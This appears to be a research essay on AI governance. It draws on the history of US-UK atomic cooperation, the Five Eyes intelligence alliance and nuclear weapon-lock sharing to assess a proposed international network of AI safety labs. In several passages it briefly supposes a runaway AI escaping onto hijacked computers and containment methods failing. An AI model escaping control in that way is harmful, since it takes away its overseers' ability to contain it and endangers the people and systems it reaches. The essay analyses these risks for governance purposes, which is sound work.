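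After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the two governments discussed coming much closer to a merger of their atomic programs, with American-made bombs stored in Britain. Those talks collapsed early in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had gone to Los Alamos with the British mission and later held a senior post at Harwell, Britain's main atomic research center. American codebreakers had identified him from a wartime Soviet message. A London court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, as the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* recounts.

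### The repair

Britain tested a fission bomb in October 1952 and a successful hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik a month before the hydrogen bomb test, and American leaders now saw more use for allied scientists. In 1958 Congress amended the McMahon Act so that the government could share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on atomic weapons. Only Britain qualified, and any other ally that wanted access could see that it would have to build a bomb first.

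The resulting Mutual Defence Agreement is still in force. The US Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls it the most comprehensive agreement of its kind the United States has with any country. The agreement covers atomic weapons, submarine reactors and work against nuclear terrorism. The British Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* notes that the United States may supply non-nuclear parts but not complete weapons, and that the arrangement saves Britain a good deal of money.

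Until 2024, the Mutual Defense Agreement's provisions on transferring nuclear materials and equipment expired unless the two governments renewed them, most recently every ten years. IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) reports that an amendment signed in July 2024 removed the end date. The amendment took effect that November. In the Financial Times article *US and UK plan indefinite extension of nuclear weapons co-operation pact* (2024), Malcolm Chalmers of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said Britain no longer had to worry about a future American administration using renewal as leverage. The Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* reports that seven members of Parliament asked for a debate on whether the extension violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

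Britain still depends on the United States, even though their treaty has no end date. Its nuclear submarines carry American Trident missiles, and Defense One's *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship* (2026) describes the wider relationship between the two countries as "on shaky ground". A junior member of an AI network would be in a similar position if it relied on a partner's models or computing power, whatever the terms of the treaty.

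### What the spies were worth

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He also warned that plutonium tends to undergo fission spontaneously, a problem Soviet physicists could not discover for themselves because they had no samples. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet equivalent of Los Alamos, told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, had copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

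Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet bomb program fall between six months and three years. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov put it at one or two years at most, in an interview recalled in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a range of six months to two years. According to the summary of Holloway's research in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying, which implies that spying saved roughly two or three years. Even a one-year delay could have mattered, because it would have moved the first Soviet test past the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950.

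Fuchs's spying saved the Soviet Union only limited time because bomb design was not the main obstacle. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. Kurchatov reckoned that a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany saved a year in building his first experimental reactor, about as much time as Fuchs saved by some estimates. Later, trouble with plutonium production forced engineers to shut down a reactor for a year. A stolen AI model is a finished product, so a comparable leak from an AI lab could save a rival much more time.

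Sharing caused some of these leaks. American officials had relied on British vetting when they admitted Fuchs, and Nunn May worked in a joint laboratory. But Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also spied at Los Alamos, were Americans. A purely American project would therefore have leaked too, though it would not have included Fuchs, the best-placed spy. Soviet agents in London had obtained the British report on the bomb by October 1941, well before the Quebec Agreement.

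The stolen reports are also a test of whether fear of a secret program makes outsiders speed up. At first they had little effect. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected that the 1941 report was a trap, and the Soviet Union was fighting a German invasion. A small research program began late in 1942. In May 1945, two months before the first American test, Beria and Kurchatov asked for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

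After Hiroshima, Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet program, including uranium miners in Eastern Europe. Moscow was frightened by proof that the bomb worked and that the Americans would use it. A secret AI network might likewise attract little response until it demonstrated something spectacular. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because unlike the wartime Soviet Union, China is not fighting for survival, and it already takes AI seriously.

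Secrecy misled the Americans about the size of their lead. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* compares forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get a bomb and finds that people with more access to secrets tended to guess later dates. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, told the Senate in November 1945 that it would probably take 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. He knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, which looked decisive. But uranium turned out to be fairly common once people searched for it, and Stalin could force an entire economy to do so. According to a CIA history, the agency's own forecasts became "more precise but less accurate" as analysts refined them.

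The Americans had underestimated Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb, the opposite of their mistake in the missile race of the 1950s, when they overestimated Soviet strength. They were therefore shocked to discover, when the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949, that the race was close. Within months, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

### Whether exclusion produced more bombs

American restrictions on sharing atomic secrets were partly a response to the British bomb program as well as a cause of it. Churchill approved a British bomb in 1941, when no one had excluded Britain from anything. Arneson's memorandum shows that Britain announced its plutonium reactors before April 1946, months before the McMahon Act, and lists Britain's plans for its own program among the reasons for rethinking the partnership. These dates cast doubt on the usual account, which *Quebec Agreement* repeats, that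 the act "led directly" to Britain's decision in January 1947 to build a bomb.

Exclusion probably hardened Britain's decision to build its own bomb, and it certainly made the program more expensive. After a bruising conversation with the American secretary of state in 1946, the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told colleagues that Britain had to have a bomb with a Union Jack on it. Still, Britain could build on what its scientists had learned at Los Alamos. One of them, William Penney, led the design of the British bomb. An AI network would have the same problem, because a partner that left would keep what its researchers had learned.

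The 1949 talks suggest that Britain might have accepted a smaller bomb program in return for full access to American atomic information. But Britain has kept its own weapons despite having generous access since 1958, so it evidently wanted more than information.

France was more clearly excluded. French physicists had been among the leaders in atomic research in 1939, and in 1940 two of them took France's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, to Britain. Several French scientists later worked at the Montreal laboratory. Under the Quebec Agreement, Britain could not tell France the results of this work unless the Americans agreed, and they did not. France set up its own atomic energy commission in October 1945, with Montreal veterans on its staff.

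French leaders moved toward a bomb gradually during the 1950s. The Suez crisis of 1956, when American pressure forced Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt, persuaded many of them that they could not depend on the United States. After Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958, he sought the same treatment as Britain, but Washington refused. France tested a bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. The Americans then tried to slow French work on a hydrogen bomb by blocking exports of advanced computers, but France tested one in 1968.

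In the early 1970s the Nixon administration changed course and began helping France in secret, as the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in 1989. Part of the help was "negative guidance", which was meant to stay within American law. French scientists described what they planned to try, and American scientists told them when they were on the wrong track. This saved France time and money on warheads and missiles, and French forces coordinated more closely with NATO's plans. The help came too late to affect whether France became a nuclear power. British and French officials met in London in November 2026 to advance nuclear cooperation between their countries, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026).

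Together, the two cases are decent evidence that excluding a capable ally does not keep it out of a race. They are much weaker evidence that including the ally would keep it out, because the desire for national prestige and doubts about American protection would have remained.

### The alternative of openness

Some of the scientists who worked on the bomb thought the Allies should tell the Soviet Union about it. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and advised Los Alamos. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin that the project existed, without giving technical details, so that talks on controlling the weapon could begin before anyone used it. The two leaders rejected the idea in a note that September and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

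In June 1945 Chicago scientists led by James Franck made a related argument to the American government. The Franck Report predicted that secrecy could not protect the American lead for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement. It recommended first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place.

Washington proposed international control after the war. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of March 1946 called for a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine and every plant producing bomb material, and would license and inspect civilian reactors. It would also run its own laboratories, whose research would include weapons. Part of the reasoning, according to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, was that people without up-to-date knowledge would not recognize a new threat. Bengio's defensive labs would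 also work at the frontier, but the 1946 plan would have put such research under an international body.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, but the Soviet government wanted them destroyed first. The forum post *You need to know about the Baruch plan* recounts that the Soviets also objected to intrusive inspections, and that negotiations continued until they tested their own bomb in 1949. Under the plan, the weaker side had to stop while the leader kept its advantage, and Salib sees the same obstacle to an AI deal with China.

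Secrecy may have helped drive the arms race. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) list excessive secrecy among the factors that eroded support for international control, along with growing hostility between the powers, concerns about sovereignty and American domestic politics. Holloway points out that Washington and Moscow held no substantive talks about the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946. Keeping the project secret from Stalin was also pointless, because his spies had already told him about it. He therefore knew that his allies were hiding it and could draw his own conclusions about why.

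Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began his history of the Soviet bomb but had changed his mind by the end. He concluded that the Soviet program would have gone ahead whatever anyone told Stalin, who objected mainly to the American monopoly and would have wanted his own bomb. He still thinks Truman should have spoken frankly at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, because it might have made relations less hostile, though he acknowledges that Stalin might have heard it as a threat.

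Holloway's later view is more convincing on whether the Soviet Union would have built a bomb regardless. He reached it after working through Soviet sources, against his original inclination, and it fits the size of the program before and after Hiroshima. Secrecy may plausibly have made the race more bitter, but that is harder to test. This suggests that an AI network would lose little by being open about its existence and purpose, and that such openness is worth trying, but nobody should expect it to dissuade a rival from acquiring advanced AI.

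### The nuclear analogy

The atomic case is unusually well documented, so historians can say with some confidence who decided what and when. But they cannot know how the partnership would have gone without Fuchs, Stalin or Hiroshima. It also began in a world war and broke up as the Cold War started, so they cannot simply blame its collapse on the terms of the Quebec Agreement.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists critics' objections to them. AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms. AI work is digital and hard to detect, private companies do most of it, it changes quickly, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. In a passage reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*,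 Zaidi and Dafoe add that more bombs bring a country little once it can reliably retaliate against a nuclear attack, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. A country that catches up in an AI race may therefore see no reason to slow down.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disputes about where the line lay between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology. She objects to the simplified history, which both sides of this debate tend to use, and to the claim often made that this line is clear for nuclear technology and blurred for AI. Governments settled the line through years of negotiation, and they adopted the rules that states would accept, which were not always the most foolproof ones.

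Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that differences can be instructive too. One such difference is the role of companies. In 1943 two leaders could pool nearly all the important research because their governments controlled it. The secrets the American government would share today belong largely to private firms, which may not want to give them to a foreign laboratory and which already employ many of the people a network would need.

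## How intelligence alliances share secrets and cut members off

In March 1946, five months before Congress barred most atomic sharing, Britain and the United States agreed to share signals intelligence, which is information gathered by intercepting and decoding communications. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined later, forming the Five Eyes, the group Bengio suggested for his network. The agreement is still in force, but its members have also withheld secrets from one another and from outside partners.

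### The wartime bargain

The 1946 agreement grew out of one the U.S. War Department (1943) approved in June 1943. The Americans took main responsibility for reading Japanese army and air force codes, and the British took German and Italian ones. Each side promised to tell the other everything about how it intercepted and solved them. The two sides decided not to duplicate the work on German machine ciphers, because it needed many people and each extra person made a leak more likely.

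American officers who received the decoded messages had to follow Britain's security rules. They had to burn the most secret messages after acting on them, and they could not attack a ship that a message had revealed until reconnaissance had given the enemy another explanation for the attack. The two armies adopted identical rules because a leak in one theater of war would have deprived them of the source everywhere.

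American codebreakers also went to Britain to learn to solve the German ciphers using British machines. Major General George Strong, the head of US Army intelligence, recommended the agreement partly because this experience would help the Americans become independent in codebreaking. They did, and the American agency eventually grew much larger than the British one.

### Sharing by default

The 1946 agreement required Britain and the United States to give each other their results "without request and as a matter of routine", according to the Associated Press' *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. The handling rules appear in the *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), which the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, released in 2010. Each government kept a complete list of the people cleared to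 see the material and told the other which departments they worked in and roughly how many there were. Those people had to stay silent permanently, even if a newspaper published the secret.

The agreement also required each side to keep the other informed about every technique it used or discovered. Each could lend, sell or give the other machines, and place working groups inside the other's agencies. The codebreakers exchanged regular reports on every cipher they were studying or had stopped working on.

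In peacetime, each country chose the tasks that suited its own needs, and the two then agreed on which duplicated work to drop. A revised appendix in NSA's *New UKUSA Agreement* (1955) rejected the wartime approach of giving one country sole responsibility for a major task. A country that had to give up a task it had accepted was supposed to warn its partner as soon as possible, according to NSA's *Tabular Comparison* of the early rules.

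Under the revised agreement, which the two agencies had settled informally by October 1956, a country needed its partner's consent to withhold results. It could withhold a method without consent if its "special interests" required it, but it had to tell the partner and describe the method well enough to convey its importance. Either country could leave the agreement at any time by giving notice.

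### Members and outsiders

According to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), the UKUSA agreement was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956. Australia and New Zealand had already been working with Britain for years. *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (Filer, 2019) describes a British delegation that visited in late 1946 to discuss plans for a New Zealand intercept station.

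Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not join as equals. In the 1956 text, they are neither parties to the agreement nor "third parties", the term for everyone else. The United States needed Britain's approval to make arrangements with Australia or New Zealand, but for Canada it only had to ask for Britain's views. The three countries received the technical material relevant to their tasks after formally promising to follow the security rules. Australia's signals center in Melbourne had British, Australian and New Zealand staff, with Britain in charge of technical matters.

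Under the UKUSA Agreement, Britain and the United States each needed the other's consent before working with a third party, and had to share whatever they got from that party. Third parties usually supply intelligence in return for technology or money, according to Akarinohon's encyclopedia article *UKUSA Agreement*. The same article reports that no Australian prime minister knew about the agreement until 1973, even though Australia was a member.

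A 1961 British-American security agreement, quoted in Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018), applies originator control to classified information in general, not just signals intelligence. The country receiving a secret also may not use it "for other than the purpose given" and must respect patents and trade secrets. Companies controlled by a third country cannot normally receive classified contracts, a rule that would exclude some partnerships between AI firms.

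Privacy International objects that governments also use originator control to keep shared intelligence from their own oversight bodies. But the rule can also protect people. Canada gave the United States inaccurate intelligence about Maher Arar, and American officials sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. A country that controls how others use its information has at least some chance of preventing such misuse.

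### When members leaked

Australia suffered the harshest penalty for a leak. In October 1947 its ambassador in Washington, Norman Makin, reported that the Americans had agreed to release some research on testing guided missiles, and he expected more to follow (Makin (1947), in *Makin to Chifley*). Britain and Australia were building a rocket range together, and in February 1948 Britain asked the Americans to give Australia all their guided-missile information.

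By then, American and British codebreakers had decoded some Soviet intelligence telegrams in a program later called Venona. The telegrams showed that about a dozen Australians had given information to the Soviet embassy in Canberra. The head of MI5, Britain's security service, flew to Australia that February to warn Prime Minister Ben Chifley. The historian David Horner recounts in *The 'fourth arm' of Australia's defence* that the MI5 head could not tell Chifley where the warning came from, and that Chifley was not persuaded.

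In mid-1948 the United States stopped giving Australia any classified information. (Labour History Canberra's *Venona and the banning of the Communist Party of Australia* (2015) dates the embargo to May 20.) Britain got American permission to tell Chifley about Venona only after the embargo began. Secrecy about this evidence had delayed a remedy by several months. In September Chifley agreed to create a new security service modeled on MI5. Before setting it up, he appealed to the Americans once more, but they refused. The new service, the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, began work in March 1949 with British help.

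Creating it did not immediately end the embargo. The National Archives of Australia's *Restoration of flow of classified information to Australia* (1949) covers that year's talks in Washington and London. Politics had become mixed up with security, and in 1949 the US Navy complained of Australia's "political immaturity" and "leftish government", in a passage quoted by the Sydney Review of Books. Chifley lost the election that December to Robert Menzies, a fierce anticommunist. By the mid-1950s, the NSA and the Melbourne center were exchanging material directly.

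The embargo also interrupted research. According to a record in the Truman Library, Sir Frederick Shedden, Australia's top defense official, told the Americans that it had held up the training of Australian scientists in Britain. The embargo also seems to have interrupted the exchange of guided-missile information between Britain and the United States, because the U.S. State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information* records a 1950 agreement to resume it.

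Britain's own leaks were far worse. In the 1930s, Soviet intelligence had recruited five Cambridge graduates who went on to work for the British government. One, John Cairncross, gave the Soviets decoded German messages from Britain's wartime codebreaking center. Donald Maclean handled atomic matters at the British embassy in Washington. Kim Philby became the Washington liaison for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, in 1949 and knew about Venona.

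Venona exposed Maclean, and he fled to Moscow in May 1951 with Guy Burgess, another of the five. The head of the CIA demanded Philby's removal, and MI6 recalled him. Britain introduced more intrusive background checks. Relations suffered, but the United States did not impose a general embargo like the one it had imposed on Australia, and the signals agencies kept working together.

The largest known leak came from the American side. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a collection of documents, many of them from NSA's British counterpart, GCHQ. Some embarrassed the alliance. The Guardian's *Collection, Processing and Dissemination of Allied Communications* (2013) reproduces an NSA paper that allowed the agency, with a senior official's approval, to spy on people in partner countries without telling the partner. One permitted reason was that the partner had already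 refused to help.

No member publicly cut off the United States in response. The pressure came from campaigners outside the governments, who demanded in Common Dreams (2014) to see the alliance's current rules because they suspected the agencies were exploiting differences between national laws. Privacy International later sued for the rules and obtained the 1961 agreement, but not the current text.

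### When members disagreed

New Zealand lost access because of its policy on nuclear ships. A Labour government elected in 1984 banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from the country's ports, and in February 1985 it turned away an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. Within days, the United States cut what NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to NZ* calls "visible" intelligence and military ties.

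Accounts differ on how much intelligence New Zealand lost access to. Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* reports that all intelligence sharing stopped, while Time's *A Rise in the Temperature*, written during the dispute, lists only some intelligence sharing among the cuts. Te Ara's *Nuclear-free New Zealand* confirms that the country's signals agency stayed in the Five Eyes network, and the agency opened a second intercept station in 1989. A partial cut is more plausible, but the evidence is thin. Battersby (2023) points out that most books on the alliance barely mention New Zealand.

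The military freeze lasted a long time. AFP (2005) describes an exercise off Singapore that August as an opening after 20 years, though the United States and New Zealand had already worked together on Afghanistan. No American warship visited New Zealand again until 2016. New Zealand has kept its nuclear policy, so if the sanction was meant to reverse that policy, it failed.

Ukraine, which is outside the Five Eyes, had much less time to hold out. After President Trump and President Zelenskyy argued on camera in the Oval Office in February 2025, the United States froze military aid and then, on March 5, restricted intelligence sharing. On March 11, during talks in Saudi Arabia, Washington agreed to resume both after Ukraine accepted a proposal for a month's ceasefire (Michigan Public, 2025). The American director of national intelligence confirmed the next day that the pause was over (Kyiv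 Independent, *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*). The United States had used intelligence as leverage, and Carleton University's *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine* (2025) asks whether that could happen again.

Later that year, partners withheld intelligence from the United States because its military was attacking boats that it said were smuggling drugs. Britain stopped sharing information about such boats because it considered the attacks illegal and did not want to be complicit, according to Bertrand's *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (2025). The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks* explains that the information had come from Britain's Caribbean territories. The prime minister's office did not deny the reports.

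Canada continued to work with the US Coast Guard but told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence to target boats for deadly strikes (Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025)). Colombia's president ordered a suspension of intelligence sharing for as long as the strikes continued. The heads of both Dutch intelligence services had broader worries about human rights and the politicization of intelligence, and said they no longer shared everything, including on Russia. Two Democrats on the House intelligence committee listed these cases in a letter that November (Himes and Castro (2025), in *Letter to Director Gabbard regarding intelligence sharing*). Britain did not announce when, or whether, it would resume sharing.

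### Why some members paid more than others

| Case | Cause | What stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1948 | Leak | All American classified information | Into 1949 at least |
| Cambridge spies, 1951 | Leak | Philby's access | Permanent |
| New Zealand, 1985 | Policy | Joint exercises and some intelligence | About 20 years, with exceptions |
| Snowden, 2013 | Leak | Nothing that was made public | None |
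| Ukraine, 2025 | Policy | Much American intelligence | About a week |
| Boat strikes, 2025 | Policy | Intelligence for finding boats | No announced end |

How much the other members needed a country explains its penalty for a leak better than the damage the leak did. Australia's leaks were minor beside Philby's or Snowden's, but Australia lost the most. In 1948 the United States got little from Australia that it could not do without, whereas Britain had skilled codebreakers and listening posts around the world. National Security UK (2010) mentions a listening post in Hong Kong that was particularly useful to the NSA during the Vietnam War.

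Klaus Fuchs's confession in 1950 ended talks between Britain and the United States on merging their atomic programs. Kim Philby's exposure a year later did no comparable harm to their cooperation on signals intelligence. The Americans still needed Britain's listening posts, though they no longer needed British help to build bombs.

Other explanations are possible. Chifley was slow to act on the warnings, while MI6 removed Philby quickly. Snowden acted against his government's wishes, and the other members could hardly punish the United States for failing to stop a leak that had hurt it most. The public knows only about quarrels too large to hide, so smaller cuts may have followed a different pattern.

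Still, the alliance seems to have survived because its members need each other, though American dominance explains who usually gets punished. Britain depends heavily on its partners. Its government described intelligence from foreign states as "a significant proportion" of its total store on terrorism and organized crime, according to a ruling by the British judge Burton. A smaller member can withhold what only it has, as Britain did in the Caribbean, but it would struggle to impose an Australian-style embargo on Washington. Ukraine relied on American intelligence during a war, and Washington could stop sharing it with little immediate harm to itself.

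### From intelligence reports to research

The alliance's members have shared codebreaking methods, machines and staff as well as finished reports. Because codebreaking is partly research, the alliance is a closer precedent for AI labs than one that exchanged only reports. But much of its flexibility comes from the reports. An analyst can write a report that hides how the information was obtained, and a government can stop sending reports on one subject while still sending others. Reports also go out of date, so a partner that stops receiving them is soon less well informed.

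A method for detecting a runaway AI is harder to share this way, because the partner has to know how it works to test or improve it. The lab that shared it also cannot take it back, just as the Americans could not take back what British scientists had learned at Los Alamos. Expelling a member would protect only future work, so the decision to admit one matters more than it does for intelligence reports.

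The same problem weakens promises about use. When Britain objected to the boat strikes, it could stop sending information that the Americans needed for the next one. Suppose instead that a British lab had given its partners a tool for shutting down an AI on hijacked computers, and one of them used it to attack a rival's network. Britain could refuse to send updates, but the partner would still have the tool. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (2025) argues that states have a duty to stop helping with unlawful strikes, and a supplier of defensive AI could face a similar claim even after it stopped sending updates.

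Copying the alliance's rules would not ensure that labs shared their best work. Members could withhold a method without their partner's consent, and in a research network that exception would cover most of the valuable work. The duty to tell the partner about a withheld method is more useful, because researchers would know that something was missing and roughly how much it mattered. The 1956 text also forbids passing intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially unless the partner consents. That rule would have to change, because private companies run many of the computers that an AI defense would have to protect.

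Labs would also have to share their failures, or a partner might rely on a containment method that had already failed elsewhere. The codebreakers' reports on abandoned ciphers are a limited precedent, because admitting that a foreign cipher was too hard did them little harm. A lab that reported an escape would be exposing a weakness in its own systems, and perhaps in a product that a domestic company was selling.

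Staff exchanges would help, because people can explain what went wrong in more detail than a report can. They would also make a cutoff more disruptive, as the Australian scientists found in 1948. The history of the Five Eyes suggests that a small country could protect itself by having something its partners could not replace, such as a specialized lab or a large share of the computing power. But that would undermine Bengio's main reason for having several labs, because losing any one of them would leave a gap the others could not fill.

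## When rival states have shared safety technology

Allies share secrets partly to make each other stronger. Rivals don't have that motive, but a state may still want to protect a rival's weapons from accidents, thieves and disobedient officers, because it could be the victim. For this reason, the United States gave its rivals some help with nuclear safety during and after the Cold War. What it gave and what it refused to give are the best available evidence on whether sharing with a rival speeds up a race.

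### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon so that nobody can arm it without the code. According to Columbia University, the lock is meant to stop people including terrorists with a stolen bomb, deranged American officers, and allies who host American bombs and might want to use them without American approval.

The United States originally worried about its allies. By 1960, American nuclear bombs were loaded on the aircraft of several NATO countries, sometimes guarded by a single American sentry. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, saw this on a tour with members of Congress and pressed for locks on the weapons. President Kennedy agreed in June 1962. His order in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) covered all the weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed" to NATO commands, whether American or allied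 forces held them.

That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks at an arms control conference in Michigan, hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. He explained their purpose and the general idea behind them but gave no designs. Knowing that the locks could be built, and that the Americans thought them worth building, was probably most of what a capable weapons laboratory needed. The Soviet Union later fitted locks of its own, though the public record does not show how much McNaughton's description helped.

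China got less help. Agnew, by then retired as director of Los Alamos, visited the Chinese nuclear test site in the early 1980s and returned with a Chinese request for help with the locks. Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recounts in his memoir *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that the Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The legal argument was also weak, because the treaty's ban on helping other countries make nuclear weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear powers, and the treaty counts China as an existing one. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had gone to Russia for help instead.

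Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and became an American partner against al-Qaeda in 2001. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. But it did not share the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognize Pakistan as a nuclear power, which strengthened the legal objection to sharing them, and American officials feared that explaining a modern lock would reveal too much about the weapon around it. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling the bomb.

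Some analysts also worried that better locks could lead a country to keep its weapons ready to fire. A country without good locks can protect its bombs by storing the warheads away from the missiles, as Pakistan was thought to do. This is clumsy, but it gives leaders time to think in a crisis. Once the warheads have reliable locks, the army can argue for keeping the weapons assembled. Such risk compensation could leave the world worse off even if every lock worked perfectly.

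America's experience gives this worry some support. Kennedy's order covered weapons that had not yet reached Europe, and by the late 1960s the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons there. The locks made that policy easier to defend, but the military had planned much of the build-up before they existed, so they may have had little effect on it. The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s are a poor test of risk compensation because most of the help went to storing, moving and dismantling weapons, and making it safer to dismantle old warheads gives a state no reason to deploy more. A reliable way to shut down a runaway AI model would be more like the locks, since it could make deploying the model easier to defend.

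### Ding's explanation

The United States helped the Soviet Union with safety technology at the height of the Cold War but refused to help China decades later, even though its relations with China were much better. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the decision to help depends on how complicated the technology is.

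A state can share a simple safety technology by describing it. The first permissive action links, which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use, were simple enough to share in a speech. Later locks were part of the weapon's inner workings, so nobody could explain them properly without discussing the weapon. No document could convey everything the recipient needed, because much of the expertise is tacit knowledge that people acquire only by working together, such as which part tends to fail or which test results to distrust.

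Sharing complicated technologies requires scientists on both sides who already know each other. They need a common vocabulary and enough experience to have useful discussions without revealing secrets, and their governments have to trust them to do so. Ding expects sharing to fail without these relationships, even when both governments would gain from it.

| Recipient | Technology | Ties between weapons scientists | Outcome |
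|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Early locks | Very few | Shared in outline |
| China, 1990s | Modern locks and warhead safety | Some, under close supervision | Withheld |
| Pakistan, around 1998–2003 | Modern locks | Very few | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security technology | Strong | Shared |

Ding weighs this account against political ones. Hostility does not explain who got help, because the Soviet Union received it in 1962, when it should have been the last candidate. The risk of accident or theft does not explain it either, because Pakistan, where that risk seemed highest, did not receive the locks. Nonproliferation law could explain the refusal to Pakistan, but not why Washington treated China and Russia differently from each other, because both are recognized nuclear powers.

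Complexity explains the Soviet case better than politics does, but the contrast between Russia and China is less convincing. Russia in the 1990s was well connected to American scientists, but it was also broke and no longer an enemy, and Americans were frightened of what might happen to its bombs. China was stable and rising. With only four cases and this many differences between them, it's hard to say which difference mattered.

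Political decisions also helped create the ties between scientists that Ding emphasizes. American and Soviet weapons scientists got to know each other in 1988 because their governments ordered them to run a joint experiment. Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting Los Alamos for years and wanted to do more, but officials in Washington kept the contacts narrow. Relationships between scientists look necessary for sharing complicated technology, but they were not enough to make governments permit it.

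RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes that contacts between AI experts now may make cooperation possible later. It also warns that helping China with safety could advance its AI capabilities, and suggests that risk management procedures and incident reports may be safer subjects than technical work.

### The exchange with Russia

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint experiment in measuring nuclear tests. Each country set off an underground explosion at its own test site and let the other measure its force with a buried cable that the shock wave crushed as it spread. Soviet scientists realized that the cable might also pick up an electromagnetic pulse containing secret information about the bomb. At first they struggled even to state the problem, because a full explanation would have given away the secret. The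 solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the Americans did not need for their measurement. Evgeny Avrorin, a senior scientist at a Soviet weapons institute, tells this story in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), and says the most important result of the experiment was trust.

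After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia had to bring thousands of warheads home and dismantle many of them, with very little money. In December 1992, Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos for a meeting on another subject asked on the sidelines whether they could discuss problems with dismantling warheads. The US government was slow to answer. While the two governments prepared for negotiations, the laboratories held four symposia between October 1993 and March 1994. CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* describes the topics as "sensitive but unclassified".

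The formal agreement followed in December 1994 and took effect the next June. Its rules, in the U.S. and Russian governments' *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994), are worth setting out because they show how cautious even a friendly exchange between nuclear rivals was:

- The two sides could exchange only unclassified information.
- Either side could mark what it sent as sensitive. The recipient then had to limit the number of people who saw it and could not pass it to a third country without consent.
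- The recipient could use the information only for the purposes of the agreement.
- A joint committee approved the program of exchanges by consensus.
- The agreement lasted five years unless both sides renewed it, and either could leave with six months' notice.

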